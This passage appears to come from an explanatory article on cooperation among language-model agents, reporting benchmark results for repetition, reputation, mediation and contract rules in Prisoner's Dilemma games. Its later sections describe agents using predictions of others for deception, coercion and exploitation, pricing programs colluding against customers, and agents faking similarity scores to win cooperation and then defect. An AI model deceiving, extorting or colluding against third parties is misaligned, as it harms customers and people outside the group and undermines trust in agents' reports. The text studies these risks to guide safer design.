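The Prisoner's Dilemma in this experiment gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets 1 instead of 3, and one who cooperates with a defector gets 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Each player therefore gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

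Repetition favors cooperation here, as it did against tit-for-tat. With an 80% chance of another round after each round, always cooperating with a player who reciprocates earns 10 points on average, while always defecting earns 7.

The table shows average results over the four games, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

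| Rule | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, also records of the partner's partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o died out under selection with no added rule because others exploited it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated. A trained preference for others' payoffs can also produce cooperation, but a designer who controls only the platform can't assume every agent has one.

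Reputation worked worst, although in theory it can support cooperation as well as the others. A record is hard to judge because an agent that defected may have been punishing a defector or exploiting a cooperator. Seeing the records of the partner's partners should help tell these motives apart, but the average score was lower with this information. The difference was small compared with the variation between games. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

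*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests that agents find contracts and mediators easier to use because the new incentives are explicit. It also cautions that another implementation of reputation, such as one with an agreed norm for judging records, might do better. Contracts also require someone to enforce them and something the agents can transfer as payment.

Even with these rules, cooperation isn't guaranteed. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract. The gains may also be uneven. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. They describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games.

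### The same predictions can do harm

Understanding is dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve good and harmful ends. An agent that knows what others believe, want and will do can use this knowledge for:

- **Deception.** A liar has to know what the listener already believes and which false statement would change the listener's choice.
- **Coercion.** A threat works if giving in is better for the victim than the threatened harm. A blackmailer who knows that a secret is worth 1,000 to someone can safely demand 900.
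- **Exploitation.** An agent that can predict how another learns can extort it, by making cooperation barely worthwhile.
- **Collusion.** Agents can cooperate with each other at the expense of people outside the group.

Collusion is the hardest to detect with the tests described so far, because the agents do cooperate. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 8, to 100 customers. When they compete, both charge 10, for a total profit of 200. If their pricing programs learn to cooperate and both charge 14, perhaps 80 customers still buy. The shops' total profit rises by 280 to 480, but the remaining customers pay 320 more in total, and 20 go without. A test that measured only the programs' rewards would count this as a success.

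Rules that support cooperation can also help colluders. If two competing shops interact repeatedly, each has a reason not to undercut the other, and a private contract could fine a shop that did. Tewolde therefore argues that evaluators should ask who benefits and who is harmed, rather than assume that more cooperation is safer.

Some ways of building trust are easy to manipulate. Tewolde describes an experiment in which agents received a score for how similar they were to the other player. They cooperated more when the score was higher, and it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or was arbitrary. An agent that could fake a high score could use it to attract cooperation and then defect.

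### Which abilities to develop first

One reply is that broad gains in cooperative ability should do more good than harm. Cooperation benefits those who take part, and fewer agents are left out when more of them have the ability. Gains in coercive skill may partly cancel out, as when two chess players both improve and neither wins more often. This argument is weaker if one side improves much faster, or if coercion destroys things instead of transferring them. It also doesn't rule out harm to outsiders, since two equally skilled shops could cooperate at their customers' expense.

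A more cautious response is to choose which abilities to develop. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls for "differential progress", or advancing abilities that reliably improve overall welfare ahead of those that are dangerously dual-use. Its examples include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed.

Verification encourages honesty because it makes lying riskier without penalising those who tell the truth. Suppose a seller gains 20 from a successful lie and loses 30 if caught. The seller gains from lying, on average, only if the chance of being caught is below 40%, so a buyer who can check half of all claims makes lying a losing choice. By contrast, being better at predicting what the buyer will believe helps both honest and dishonest sellers.

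An agent that can make binding commitments on its own can make both its promises and its threats credible. A contract that needs every party's consent is less useful for threats, because the victim can refuse to sign, but it doesn't protect people who aren't asked to sign.

The evidence for developing such abilities first is limited. CoopEval shows that mediators and contracts can lead selfish language models to cooperate, but its games contain no outsiders whom that cooperation could harm. Tewolde lists collusion against third parties, deceptive opponents and the exploitation of weaker agents as questions for ongoing work. A direct test would add a customer to the shops' game, give the sellers one ability at a time, and measure what each seller and the customer gain or lose.
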